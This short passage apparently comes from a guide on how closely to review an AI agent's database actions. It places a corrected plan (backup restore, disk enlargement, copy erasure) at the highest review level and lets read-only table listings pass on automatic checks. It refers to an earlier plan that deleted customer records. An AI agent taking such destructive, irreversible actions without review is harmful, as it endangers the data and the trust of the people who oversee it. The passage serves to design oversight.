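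The corrected example plan belongs at the highest level. It no longer deletes customer records, but a mistake in restoring the backup, enlarging the disk or erasing the copy could still be permanent. If the engineer later asks the agent only to list the tables by size, automatic checks should be enough.
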